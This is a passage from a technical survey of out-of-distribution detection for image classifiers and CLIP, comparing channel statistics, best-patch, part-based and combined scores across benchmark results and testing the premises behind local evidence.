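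That last step works only if the gap widens by the same amount in every channel. Suppose a class has weights of 2 and −1, which satisfy the condition because they add up to 1. If the gap widens by 1 in the first channel and by 3 in the second, the gap in the class's logit shrinks by 1, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1.

The assumption about the weights also matters more for detection than for classification. Hassan and colleagues point out that one can always satisfy it by adding a constant $c$ to all the weights, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But this adds $c \sum_i h_i$ to every logit and so raises the energy score by the same amount. Because that amount varies between images, the change can alter which images an energy detector accepts.

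A wider gap between the mean ID and OOD scores doesn't guarantee better detection, because the scores within each group may spread out too. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 1 apart, the AUROC is about 76%. If the gap doubles to 2 but both standard deviations rise to 4, the AUROC falls to about 64%.

The explanation is also weakest for DAVIS's largest gains, on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, because the proof concerns logits and those gains came from nearest-neighbour distances. Multiplying all feature vectors by the same constant multiplies all these distances by that constant, so the ranking of images doesn't change. A uniform increase in feature size therefore can't explain the gains. The standard deviations must change the features more in some images or channels than in others.

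### Stronger responses or more concentrated ones

A channel's standard deviation combines two properties. If its values are never negative and its mean is not zero, then

$$\sigma_i = \mu_i \times \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

The mean measures how strong a channel's response is overall, and the ratio of $\sigma$ to the mean measures how concentrated it is. The Hoyer score of the channel's values always rises with this ratio. Doubling every value doubles $\sigma$ but leaves the ratio unchanged, so a gain from adding $\sigma$ could come from stronger responses, more concentrated ones or both. DAVIS doesn't test the ratio by itself.

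*Catalyst*, which Hassan and colleagues released in February 2026, allows a useful comparison because it tries the mean alongside the other two statistics. Let $s_i$ be the mean, standard deviation or maximum of channel $i$. Catalyst caps each $s_i$ at a limit $c$, adds the results over all channels and multiplies an existing score by the sum:

$$S_{\text{Catalyst}} = S \times \sum_i \min(s_i, c)$$

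The cap prevents a few extreme channels from dominating. A high nearest-neighbour distance means the image is unfamiliar, so Catalyst divides that distance by the sum instead.

The pooled vector already contains the means, so any gain from the version that uses them can't come from information lost in pooling. Energy also uses the means, but only through each class's weights. The capped sum measures how strongly the channels respond overall, regardless of class. The table gives average FPR95 over four OOD sets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR.

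| Known classes and network (FPR95, %) | Energy | Energy × means | Energy × standard deviations | Energy × maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 57.48 | 28.42 | 29.75 | 29.89 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.20 | 31.92 | 31.91 | 31.83 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 50.68 | 29.54 | 29.12 | 29.45 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 58.87 | 36.71 | 33.63 | 33.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.50 | 24.85 | 17.72 | 16.59 |
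| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.21 | 52.93 | 46.29 | 45.96 |

On ImageNet, the means account for all or nearly all of the improvement on three of the four networks. With nearest-neighbour scoring on ResNet-50, the means lowered FPR95 from 64.05% to 31.11%, while the standard deviations lowered it to 39.85% and the maxima to 39.60%. For these networks, Catalyst mostly adds a measure of overall strength that the original score did not use well.

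On CIFAR, by contrast, multiplying by the means achieved only part of the reduction that the maxima achieved, 56% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-100. The rest requires information from before pooling. That information could still be partly about strength, because a maximum can reveal a strong response in a few patches that the average dilutes.

Catalyst also tests the sum of channel entropies. Used alone as a score, it separated ID from OOD images well on CIFAR but did worse than energy on ImageNet. Multiplying an existing score by the sum reduced FPR95 by a relative 14.65% on MobileNet-V2 but had little effect on ResNet-50.

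These methods add little when the OOD images resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy had an FPR95 of 52.32%. Multiplying by the means raised it to 52.94%, and multiplying by the standard deviations lowered it to 50.93%. With DICE, multiplying by the means was more harmful, raising FPR95 from 56.56% to 65.00%. Hassan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the similarity of the two datasets' features.

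### Maximum against mean across a whole network

An older experiment compares the spatial maximum with the mean while keeping everything else the same. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, built a detector called MaSF, which combines evidence from every convolutional and dense layer:

1. Reduce each channel to its maximum over all positions.
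2. Compare that maximum with its values on training images of the predicted class. The result is a p-value, which is small if the maximum is unusually high or unusually low.
3. Combine the channels of each layer with the Simes test. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of $M q_{(i)} / i$, so a few very unusual channels are enough to produce a small result.
4. Convert each layer's result to a p-value again and combine the layers with the Fisher test, $-2 \sum_l \log q_l$, which adds up evidence from many layers.

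For example, three channels with p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 give a Simes result of 3 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.03. The third channel looks normal, but it doesn't mask the first channel's low p-value.

Haroush and colleagues tested this design with two networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and three OOD sets for each. They measured the share of OOD images the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of ID images, which equals 100% minus FPR95.

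| Test across channels, test across layers | OOD images caught with maximum (%) | OOD images caught with mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simes, Fisher (MaSF) | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Fisher, Fisher | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| Simes, Simes | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Fisher, Simes | 90.1 | 80.1 |

The maximum outperformed the mean in all four designs, by 5.3 to 10.0 percentage points. MaSF compares each statistic with its own values on training images, so the maximum gains no advantage just from being a larger number than the mean. This result is the clearest evidence that a channel's peak contains useful information that its average lacks.

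MaSF treats an unusually high or low maximum as a warning, because OOD images produced values at both ends of the range. This result doesn't support treating a high peak as a sign of a familiar image, as DAVIS with energy scoring and the best-patch score generally do.

The result also depends on using the whole network. The best version that used a single layer near the end caught 64.7% of OOD images, while a random tenth of the channels in every layer caught 95.2%. DAVIS and Catalyst read only the last spatial layer. Hassan and colleagues found that Catalyst's sums overlapped heavily between ID and OOD images in earlier layers, but they added up channel values and did not test each channel against its normal range. All of the MaSF tests in the table use small images, so they don't show how large the maximum's advantage would be on ImageNet.

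### One maximum and one minimum per layer

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) discards even more information about position. It records only the highest and lowest values that enter each activation layer, over all channels and positions. A network with 20 activation layers would yield 40 numbers, with no record of which channel or patch each came from. This version appeared in February 2026, but the method dates from a 2024 conference paper.

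COMBOOD transforms these extremes to make their distribution more symmetrical, then measures their Mahalanobis distance from the training images. This distance accounts for how the extremes usually vary together. COMBOOD adds the resulting score to a nearest-neighbour score computed from the pooled features.

Rajasekaran and colleagues combine the extremes with the nearest-neighbour part because the extremes contain information from every layer and restore some information about magnitude. The nearest-neighbour part loses magnitude when it rescales every pooled vector to length 1. The researchers therefore present the extremes as a measure of response strength and make no claim about layout.

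| Known classes and OOD images (AUROC, %) | Extremes alone | Nearest neighbours alone | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet, near | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet, far | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

The extremes alone were always worse than nearest neighbours, but adding them helped in every test except near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, one of six, where AUROC fell by 1.4 points. The averages combine very different results across OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the extremes alone reached 98.78% on house numbers, compared with 84.15% for nearest neighbours. On handwritten digits, they reached only 60.36%, compared with 82.36% for nearest neighbours.

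### Strong responses to the background

If these methods work largely because familiar images produce stronger responses, unfamiliar images that also produce strong responses can mislead them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Angular-Magnitude Likelihood and Targeted Feature Refinement*, Garg and Wang raise this objection to detectors that use the length, or norm, of the feature vector, noting that meaningless high-contrast noise in the background can occasionally produce a long vector. They show an example of a network responding to irrelevant background in an unfamiliar image, but they don't measure how often this misleads a detector.

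The objection applies more strongly to a maximum than to an average. In the first table of this section, a single patch with a value of 8 adds only 0.16 to the mean but sets the maximum to 8. Catalyst's cap limits the effect of one extreme channel, but a cluttered background that moderately activates many channels could still raise the sum.

Catalyst's results for separate OOD sets fit this concern. They come from ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the ID data.

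| OOD set (FPR95, %) | Energy | Energy × means | Energy × standard deviations | Energy × maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 52.29 | 22.29 | 15.85 | 16.08 |
| iNaturalist | 53.95 | 18.02 | 19.05 | 19.00 |
| SUN | 58.28 | 30.79 | 35.73 | 35.79 |
| Places | 65.40 | 42.59 | 48.35 | 48.68 |

The standard deviations and maxima did better than the means on textures and worse on scenes. A texture repeats much the same pattern everywhere, so a channel's values may vary little from patch to patch, and that low spread would help identify the image as unfamiliar. A scene contains many different things, and any of them could produce a high peak in some channel. Hassan and colleagues report that the sums for scenes overlap more with those for ImageNet, which they attribute to similar scenery in the two collections. Known objects in the Places images could also produce high peaks. The published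 averages don't separate these causes.

Garg and Wang propose to require evidence for a class as well as a strong response. Their score combines MSP with the norm of the features:

$$S = \alpha \log S_{\text{MSP}} + (1 - \alpha) \log \lVert z \rVert$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector from a selected block of the network. They also retrain the network with attention modules in its later blocks, meant to reduce responses to the background. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the norm alone had an average FPR95 of 25.67% over six OOD sets. Adding the modules lowered it to 17.62%, and the softmax term lowered it further to 10.61%.

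The norm wrongly accepted 0.07% of images from one version of LSUN, a collection of scenes, but 62.54% of those from Places, slightly more than MSP did. On Places, the attention modules, meant to suppress the background, reduced the rate only to 56.77%, whereas adding the softmax term, a check on which class the features support, reduced it to 38.22%.

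## The argument for local evidence, premise by premise

The case for adding local evidence to a global score rests on four premises:

1. A known class shows itself in a compact region of the image.
2. OOD images contain no region that matches a known class equally well.
3. The network responds to an unfamiliar region when there is one.
4. Local and global scores make mistakes on different images.

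Each premise holds for some images and networks and fails for others.

### A known class shows itself in a compact region

BagNets classify ImageNet photographs fairly well from small squares of each image, but they average over many squares, so their accuracy doesn't show that one square is enough to classify a photograph.

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies on this premise to choose its reference crops. It takes several random crops from every training image, keeps the one the classifier is most confident about, and then keeps only the crops with the highest confidence in each class. A new image scores well if its features resemble those of the stored crops. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, OODD had an FPR95 of 24.74% on far-OOD images, compared with 53.65% for ordinary nearest-neighbour scoring. However, OODD also collects suspicious images during testing and uses them to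 adjust later scores, so the choice of crops may explain only part of the gain.

Bird photographs provide a more direct test. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced CoOD, a detector that scores the parts of an object separately. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, and class activation maps locate them in the picture. CoOD then enlarges the object, isolates each part by blurring everything else, and encodes the result with CLIP. Let $P_y$ be the list of parts for class $y$, and let $r_{yp}$ be the softmax probability that the isolated part $p$ matches its own description. The part score is

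$$S_{\text{parts}} = \max_y \; p_y \cdot \frac{1}{|P_y|} \sum_{p \in P_y} r_{yp}$$

A class therefore scores well only if the whole image fits its name and the parts fit their descriptions on average.

The test used CUB, a set of images of 200 bird species. Within each group of related birds, half the species were known and the rest unfamiliar. With no parts, FPR95 was 73.0%, the same as for MCM. With a single part, such as the head, it was 18.7%. It was lowest with four parts, at 15.8%, and rose to 21.3% with twelve, probably because CLIP encodes very small parts poorly. Every bird has a head, so the gain must come from details specific to each species.

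However, most of this gain doesn't require looking at the parts separately. A faster version of CoOD compares the part descriptions with the vector of the whole image. With parts listed by the language model, this version had an FPR95 of 31.7% on the birds, compared with 22.7% for the full method. Better descriptions therefore account for about 41 of the 50 points by which CoOD improved on MCM. On ImageNet, the faster version had a slightly lower FPR95 than the full one (17.9% against 18.6%), though its AUROC was 0.8 points worse.

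Large objects, scenes and textures should be harder for a local score because their evidence is spread over much of the picture. In their study of level and sharpness, De la Jara and colleagues ran MCM and GL-MCM with 17 collections of known images, and the table shows seven of them. The table also includes MaxLogit, which takes the image's highest cosine with any class name and skips the softmax, so it measures how well the image matches in absolute terms.

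| Known images (FPR95, %) | MCM | GL-MCM | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 61 | 51 | 75 |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Textures | 87 | 73 | 76 |
| EuroSAT, satellite scenes | 98 | 88 | 61 |
| Quickdraw, line drawings | 97 | 96 | 40 |
| CUB, birds | 23 | 47 | 2 |
| Oxford Pets, cat and dog breeds | 8 | 11 | 0 |

Adding the best patch reduced errors on textures and satellite scenes, contrary to what the premise suggests, although the results there remained poor. The texture result is hard to interpret because the OOD images include some from the same texture collection. On the other 16 collections, adding the best patch lowered FPR95 in 12, made no difference in two and raised it in two (birds and pets).

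Object size alone probably doesn't explain the failure on birds. MaxLogit separates the bird images from the OOD images almost perfectly, so CLIP clearly recognises them as birds. But a patch of feathers may match many of the 200 species names about equally well, which gives the best match only a small lead over the others. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, a patch in an unrelated picture can get equally high confidence by chance, even if it matches every bird name badly.

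Textures also show that the best-patch score and spatial sharpness require different versions of the premise. The best-patch score requires at least one convincing region, and sharpness also requires most other regions to be unconvincing.

| Known image | A convincing patch is likely | Evidence is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Distant traffic light | Yes | Yes |
| Close-up of a zebra's flank | Yes | No |
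| Elephant filling the frame | Only at details such as the trunk | Partly |
| Kitchen, recognised by its layout | No | No |

A detector that favoured sharp class evidence would penalise the zebra image even though every patch supports the correct class. In the kitchen image, a sink or an oven could be easy to recognise without any patch being convincing evidence of a kitchen.

### OOD images contain no equally convincing region

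This premise is most plausible when the unfamiliar images differ greatly from the known classes, and it fails most often when they share parts with those classes. On CUB, where the unfamiliar images show other birds, Liu, Chang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 76.3% for GL-MCM and 73.0% for MCM, so adding the best patch made detection slightly worse. In one of their examples, a global detector misclassifies a blue grosbeak as an indigo bunting, another small blue bird. Most patches of blue plumage fit both species. The useful clue is the orange on the grosbeak's wing, which is evidence against the known class, but taking the maximum discards patches that don't fit.

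Missing parts cause the same problem. Another of their examples is a crane barge that resembles a drilling platform. If one patch shows a convincing steel frame, the best-patch score stays high no matter how many other parts of a platform are missing. An average over a list of expected parts falls with each missing part. Jia and Wang combine local and global scores in PWLR for a similar reason: a few local cues can strongly support a class that is implausible for the picture as a whole.

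The premise can also fail when the parts match but their arrangement is new. If each patch's features depended only on its own pixels, shuffling the patches of a cup photograph would change neither the highest patch confidence nor the result of global average pooling, because neither depends on the order of the patches. In such a network, adding a global score to the best-patch score could not reveal the new arrangement. Real networks mix information between neighbouring patches, so shuffling may change their scores, but not necessarily by much.

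CoOD therefore has a second score for the arrangement of parts:

1. In each part, choose the four patches whose features are closest to those of the part as a whole.
2. Pair these patches with patches from a training photograph of the same class, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Find the affine transformation that best maps one set of positions onto the other. It can shift, rotate, stretch and shear the layout.
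4. Repeat this for a varied sample of 1% of the training images, and keep the photograph with the smallest average distance between paired positions.
5. Average the similarities of the pairs, giving less weight to pairs that remain far apart.

If $K$ is the set of pairs, $s_{ij}$ their similarity and $\delta_{ij}$ the distance left after the transformation, the score is

$$S_{\text{arrangement}} = \max_y \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{(i,j) \in K} e^{-\delta_{ij}^2} s_{ij}$$

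A pair with a similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.8 if the positions coincide, but only 0.29 if they are one unit apart. The affine transformation prevents the detector from penalising a cup merely because it is tilted or far away. It can match any three points exactly, unless they lie on a line, so a misplaced part can be detected only with four or more pairs.

To test this, Liu, Chang and colleagues regrouped ImageNet classes that have similar parts in different arrangements. For a second test, they asked an image generator for surreal designs with a part in an impossible position, such as a handle inside a cup.

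| Detector (FPR95, %) | ImageNet classes with shared parts | Generated rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 78.0 | 95.5 |
| GL-MCM | 77.5 | 94.5 |
| NegLabel | 75.5 | 92.9 |
| ViM | 89.3 | 55.4 |
| CoOD, part descriptions only | 83.4 | 58.0 |
| CoOD | 66.7 | 46.4 |

MCM and GL-MCM did no better than random guessing on the generated images of rearranged objects, as the shuffling argument predicts. CoOD did much better, beating MCM by 49.1 points compared with 11.3 on real photographs, but the generated images may differ from photographs in style as well as arrangement. ViM measures how far the feature vector extends outside its usual directions and has no model of how parts fit together, yet it rejected nearly half of these images. A control with generated images of normally assembled objects would show how much style contributes.

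The arrangement score also helped on ordinary OOD tests. On 54 ImageNet classes with clearly separable parts, FPR95 was 24.0% for the baseline, about 14% for either CoOD score alone and 9.7% for their sum. CoOD was much slower than MCM, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 on the same graphics card.

Local anomaly detectors have a similar weakness. *ReTTT-AD* (2026) predicts the features of each patch from its surroundings and treats a large error as a sign of a defect. A defect that repeats regularly is easy to predict, so the error stays small. The method therefore adds a score computed from the whole image.

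An object's surroundings can be wrong for it even when every object in the image is familiar. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) argue that detectors may focus on the easiest known object and miss that its surroundings don't fit, and they propose learning which objects usually appear together. But someone collecting pictures of boats would want to keep a picture of a boat in a living room.

Finally, an unfamiliar image can contain a region that looks like a known class. A lunchbox with a dog printed on it may contain an excellent "dog" patch. An attacker could also design a small pattern to produce a high patch logit, and a score based on the maximum patch logit would give that pattern full weight. In a network that averages the logits of 196 patches, one patch would need an extra logit of 392 to raise the global logit by 2, whereas its own logit only has to reach 8 to bring the maximum up to 8.

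Adding a global score reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the COCO experiment described earlier, GL-MCM accepted an image if its global and best-patch leads added up to at least about 0.15. A planted patch with a lead of 0.15 would be enough even if the whole image favoured no class. Such a patch can also raise the global score, because self-attention can spread its influence over the whole image. Requiring several neighbouring patches to agree forces an attacker to cover a larger area, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to small known objects.

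### The network responds to the unfamiliar region

A detector can flag an unfamiliar region only if that region changes the features it uses. This matters most under the every-patch rule. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that a detector's response to a region can depend on whether the region resembles what the network was trained to look at.

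The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people notice unexpected objects more often when those objects resemble the ones they are watching.

Anthony and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 40 detectors, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks. The images were chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, pills and metal nuts. For the skin benchmarks, they trained classifiers on images without rulers, ink or colour charts to tell malignant from benign lesions. They then tested whether the detectors flagged images with ink marks or colour charts, and sorted these images by the colour of the artefact.

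The average lesion was reddish brown. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Most of the other methods also did significantly worse when the artefact differed in colour from the region the classifier had learned to examine. The usual expectation is the opposite, that images less similar to the training data are easier to detect as unfamiliar.

Red and black marks might differ in other ways, such as size or position, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the photographs. They turned reddish charts black and gave black, grey, green and blue charts the average colour of a lesion, while preserving texture. With these controls, they ruled out bias in the original images as the explanation. The effect concerns small artefacts, however. The study included only charts that covered less than a tenth of the image, because large ones were easy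 to detect in any colour.

The proposed explanation is more specific than a network that fails to see black ink. Detectors that use hidden features suffered larger drops than those based on the classifier's confidence. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in artefact colour tend to move the features along directions in which the training images already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. If $a_k$ is the deviation from the mean along direction $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the training images along that direction, the squared distance is

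$$D^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A deviation of 6 adds 36 to the sum if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 36. The network may therefore respond strongly to the ink even though that response has little effect on the detector's score. Removing these high-variance directions before scoring reduced the effect for several feature-based methods, as expected under this explanation.

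Reading patches separately would help if the main problem were dilution. A square that covers 1% of an X-ray has little influence on an average over the image but could dominate the patches it covers. Reading them separately would help less if those patches also changed mainly along discounted directions. The study doesn't distinguish these cases because its feature analysis used spatial averages. It also excluded CLIP and similar models, whose training data probably include these public images or similar artefacts.

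The best-patch score would accept an image of a clear lesion beside a black ink mark, even if the network responded perfectly to the ink, because the lesion still provides a high-confidence patch.

### Local and global scores err on different images

A second score helps only if it corrects some of the first score's mistakes. Suppose two scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each has a mean $d$ higher for ID images than for OOD images. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores within each group. Adding the scores doubles the gap to $2d$ and gives the sum a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$. The separation, measured in standard deviations, is then

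$$d_{\text{sum}} = \frac{2d}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

The AUROC is $\Phi(d_{\text{sum}}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1.5$, each score alone has an AUROC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 55.8%.

| Correlation within each group | Separation of the sum | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 93.3 | 31.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.79 | 89.8 | 44.1 |
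| 0.8 | 1.58 | 86.8 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 85.6 | 55.8 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second score adds barely one point of AUROC.

The best-patch score is often weaker than the global score, which makes the condition stricter. If two scores have separations $d_1$ and $d_2$ and correlation $\rho$, their equal-weight sum has a separation of $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. With $d_1 = 1.5$ and no correlation, the second score must have an AUROC of at least 67% for the sum to beat the first score alone. That threshold rises to 76% at a correlation of 0.4 and 83% at 0.8. A smaller weight can keep a weak second score from making the sum worse than the first score alone, but choosing that weight requires some idea of how weak the second score is.

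The correlation also has to be measured separately for ID and OOD images. Any two useful scores tend to be higher for ID images, so they are correlated in a mixture of both groups. In the example above, two scores that are independent within each group would have a correlation of 0.36 in an equal mixture.

*CORE* illustrates the benefit of weakly correlated scores, though neither of its scores is local. It splits the pooled feature vector $z$ into a part along the weights of the predicted class, $w_{\hat y}$, and a remainder:

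$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z \cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y} \rVert^2} \, w_{\hat y}, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}$$

CORE standardises two scores with ID images and adds them. The first is the ordinary energy, and the second is the cosine between $z_\perp$ and the average remainder of training images from the predicted class. An OOD image may activate the features that produce a confident prediction while its remainder points in an unusual direction.

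Across five combinations of network and known data, average AUROC was 80.6% for energy, 81.3% for the remainder and 84.9% for their sum. The reported correlation between the two scores was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another. Adding two normally distributed scores with these AUROCs and a correlation of 0.4 would give about 85%, so this simple model fits well. Taking the higher score instead of the sum gave 82.7%. GL-MCM showed the same pattern.

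*CORE* attributes the low correlation to the right angle between the two parts of the vector, but perpendicular parts can still rise and fall together. If a network produced the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two coordinates would be perfectly correlated even though their axes are perpendicular. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence than the right angle that the two parts don't rise and fall together.

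A low correlation isn't enough either. In one of the same tests, the two parts of COMBOOD had a correlation of −0.06, but one part had an AUROC of 50%, so it contributed only noise. By contrast, the two parts of NNGuide, which multiplies energy by a nearest-neighbour similarity, had a correlation of 0.75 and largely repeated each other.

*TriScore* (2026) combines energy with two other scores and compares their errors directly. It sets a separate threshold for each score so that each wrongly flags 5% of ID images, then counts the attacked images that only one score detects. Using all three thresholds at once could wrongly flag up to 15% of ID images, so a fair comparison holds the combined detector to the same 5% limit. At that limit, the combination detected about as many attacked images as the best single score. So even when scores detect different images, combining them may not improve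 detection at a strict threshold.

### A fair comparison of global, local and joint scores

Adding local evidence might improve detection for reasons unrelated to location, since almost any useful second score could help. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (July 2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues proposed a comparison that would address this. Their detector measures whether an image's features change from layer to layer in the way typical of its predicted class. It keeps one vector for the whole image at each layer, and they suggest extending it to individual patches.

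To test the extension, they propose comparing a global score, a local score and their combination. They would also include a control that uses only final-layer patches and has as much capacity as the new local score. Without this control, a gain from having more patch features could look like a gain from following them through the layers. They recommend reporting detection accuracy, how accurately the method locates unfamiliar regions, processing time and memory use.

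Their experiments with whole-image vectors show how such a test can work. They first predict the new score $D$ from the existing score $S_0$ with a straight line fitted to ID images. They then add only what the line fails to predict:

$$S = S_0 + 0.3 \, (D - a S_0 - b)$$

With a version of the Mahalanobis score as $S_0$, adding the layer-to-layer score lowered FPR95 by an average of 3.40 points. Adding another version of the Mahalanobis score instead lowered it by 3.12 points, while adding random noise raised it by 0.79. When the second Mahalanobis score was already included, adding the layer-to-layer score lowered FPR95 by a further 2.71 points. The same procedure could test the best-patch score, with MCM as $S_0$.

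The July proposal hasn't been carried out for the best-patch score, but De la Jara and colleagues' earlier study of level and sharpness contains much of what it needs. Their study also combines MCM and GL-MCM with MaxLogit, a second global score, again by keeping the lower rank. The table gives average FPR95 over the same ImageNet, CIFAR and digit tasks as before.

| FPR95 (%) | Without best patch | With best patch |
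|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| MCM with MaxLogit | 35.8 | 31.6 |

Adding MaxLogit to MCM helped more than adding the best patch did. But the best patch lowered the error rate by almost as much with MaxLogit (4.2 points) as without it (4.5 points). The two additions therefore correct largely different errors, and the best patch's benefit doesn't come simply from having a second score. This is good support for the fourth premise, at least for this version of CLIP and this mix of tasks. The two additions use different combination rules, so comparing them with each other is less exact than comparing across each row.

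A neighbouring field has a complete comparison of the three types. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an average precision of 79.97% for its global part, 89.27% for its local part and 95.44% for both together. The local part uses small traces left by image generators. These traces can appear anywhere in a generated image, whereas a patch of fur may belong to a known or an unknown animal. Local evidence is therefore probably more reliable for detecting generated images than for OOD detection.

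### Whether the gain survives a stronger global detector

Most results for the best patch compare it with MCM, a weak baseline by current standards. On the four usual OOD sets for ImageNet, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 from MCM's 42.74% to 35.25%. NegLabel, which uses only the global image vector, has a published average of 25.4%, and De la Jara and colleagues got 26.0% when they reproduced it. For this task, comparing the image with thousands of additional words helps much more than adding its best patch.

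The gain from the best patch also varies between reproductions. Liu, Chang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 37.6% for MCM and 35.7% for GL-MCM on the same four sets, an improvement of only 1.9 points. With a larger version of CLIP, adding the best patch raised FPR95 from 37.8% to 39.3%. This matches the loss on ImageNet that Li, Xiong and colleagues found with a larger CLIP model in *SeTAR*.

A better way to clean up the global score doesn't necessarily replace local evidence, however. LogitGap, from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measures the average distance between the highest logit $z'_1$ and the others:

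$$S_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K} (z'_1 - z'_j) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(z'_1 - \bar z')$$

Here $z'_j$ is the $j$-th highest logit and $\bar z'$ is the mean of all $K$. With CLIP at a temperature of 1, MCM measures almost the same lead, so the two scores rank images almost identically. LogitGap refines this by ignoring the lowest logits, which mostly add noise. In De la Jara and colleagues' test with ImageNet and a newer, harder collection of OOD sets, this lowered FPR95 only from 60.0% to 59.1%, while GL-MCM reached 53.1%.

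NegLabel remained ahead in that test, with an FPR95 of 46.2%. When De la Jara and colleagues added their level and sharpness scores, both of which include patch evidence, NegLabel's FPR95 fell only to 46.0%, and its AUROC dropped from 85.9% to 85.0%. For the related detector CSP, FPR95 rose from 41.5% to 42.3%. On this task, general-purpose local evidence added nothing useful to a strong global detector. PWLR's more specific local checks did improve NegLabel on NINCO, so local evidence can still help when it addresses a confusion that the global detector doesn't resolve.

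NegLabel's advantage depends on its vocabulary. Its extra words come from WordNet, a large English dictionary organised by meaning. They cover the things in ImageNet's OOD sets well but are less useful elsewhere. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 was 89% for NegLabel, 83% for MCM and 68% for GL-MCM. With handwritten digits, it was 70% for NegLabel and 32% for both MCM and GL-MCM. When unfamiliar images are hard to describe in words, the best patch may therefore help more than the ImageNet results suggest.

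### Rankings change with the network

The quality of two scores and the correlation between them depend on the features a detector computes them from, so a result that supports the fourth premise with one network may not hold with another. De la Jara and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and replaced CLIP with two newer models that also match images with text. Among five detectors that need only the class names, the best changed in 7 of 13 tasks. Every detector in their wider comparison, including GL-MCM and NegLabel, had an FPR95 above 80% for at least one collection of known images.

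Ordinary classifiers show the same instability. In *CORE*'s tests, nearest-neighbour scoring had an AUROC of 81.5% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and 44.8% with a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. The second result was low partly because the reference set was small, and using all the training images raised it to 77.8%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern in such changes. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on distances and directions in feature space became more competitive as the images became less similar to the training data. With Vision Transformers, the leading methods mostly measured how well a simple model of the training features could reconstruct a new image's features.

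They also tried to choose detectors based on the geometry of a network's features, measuring, among other things, how tightly each class clusters and how closely the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. They trained a selector on results from one convolutional design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18, without showing it any OOD images from the second. The selector proposed a shortlist of detectors for each network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available detector was 51% to 84% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single detector everywhere.

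That measure scores the selector by the best entry on its list, but a user would still have to choose one entry. The candidates also used pooled features or the classifier's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same measurements could predict when a best-patch score will help.
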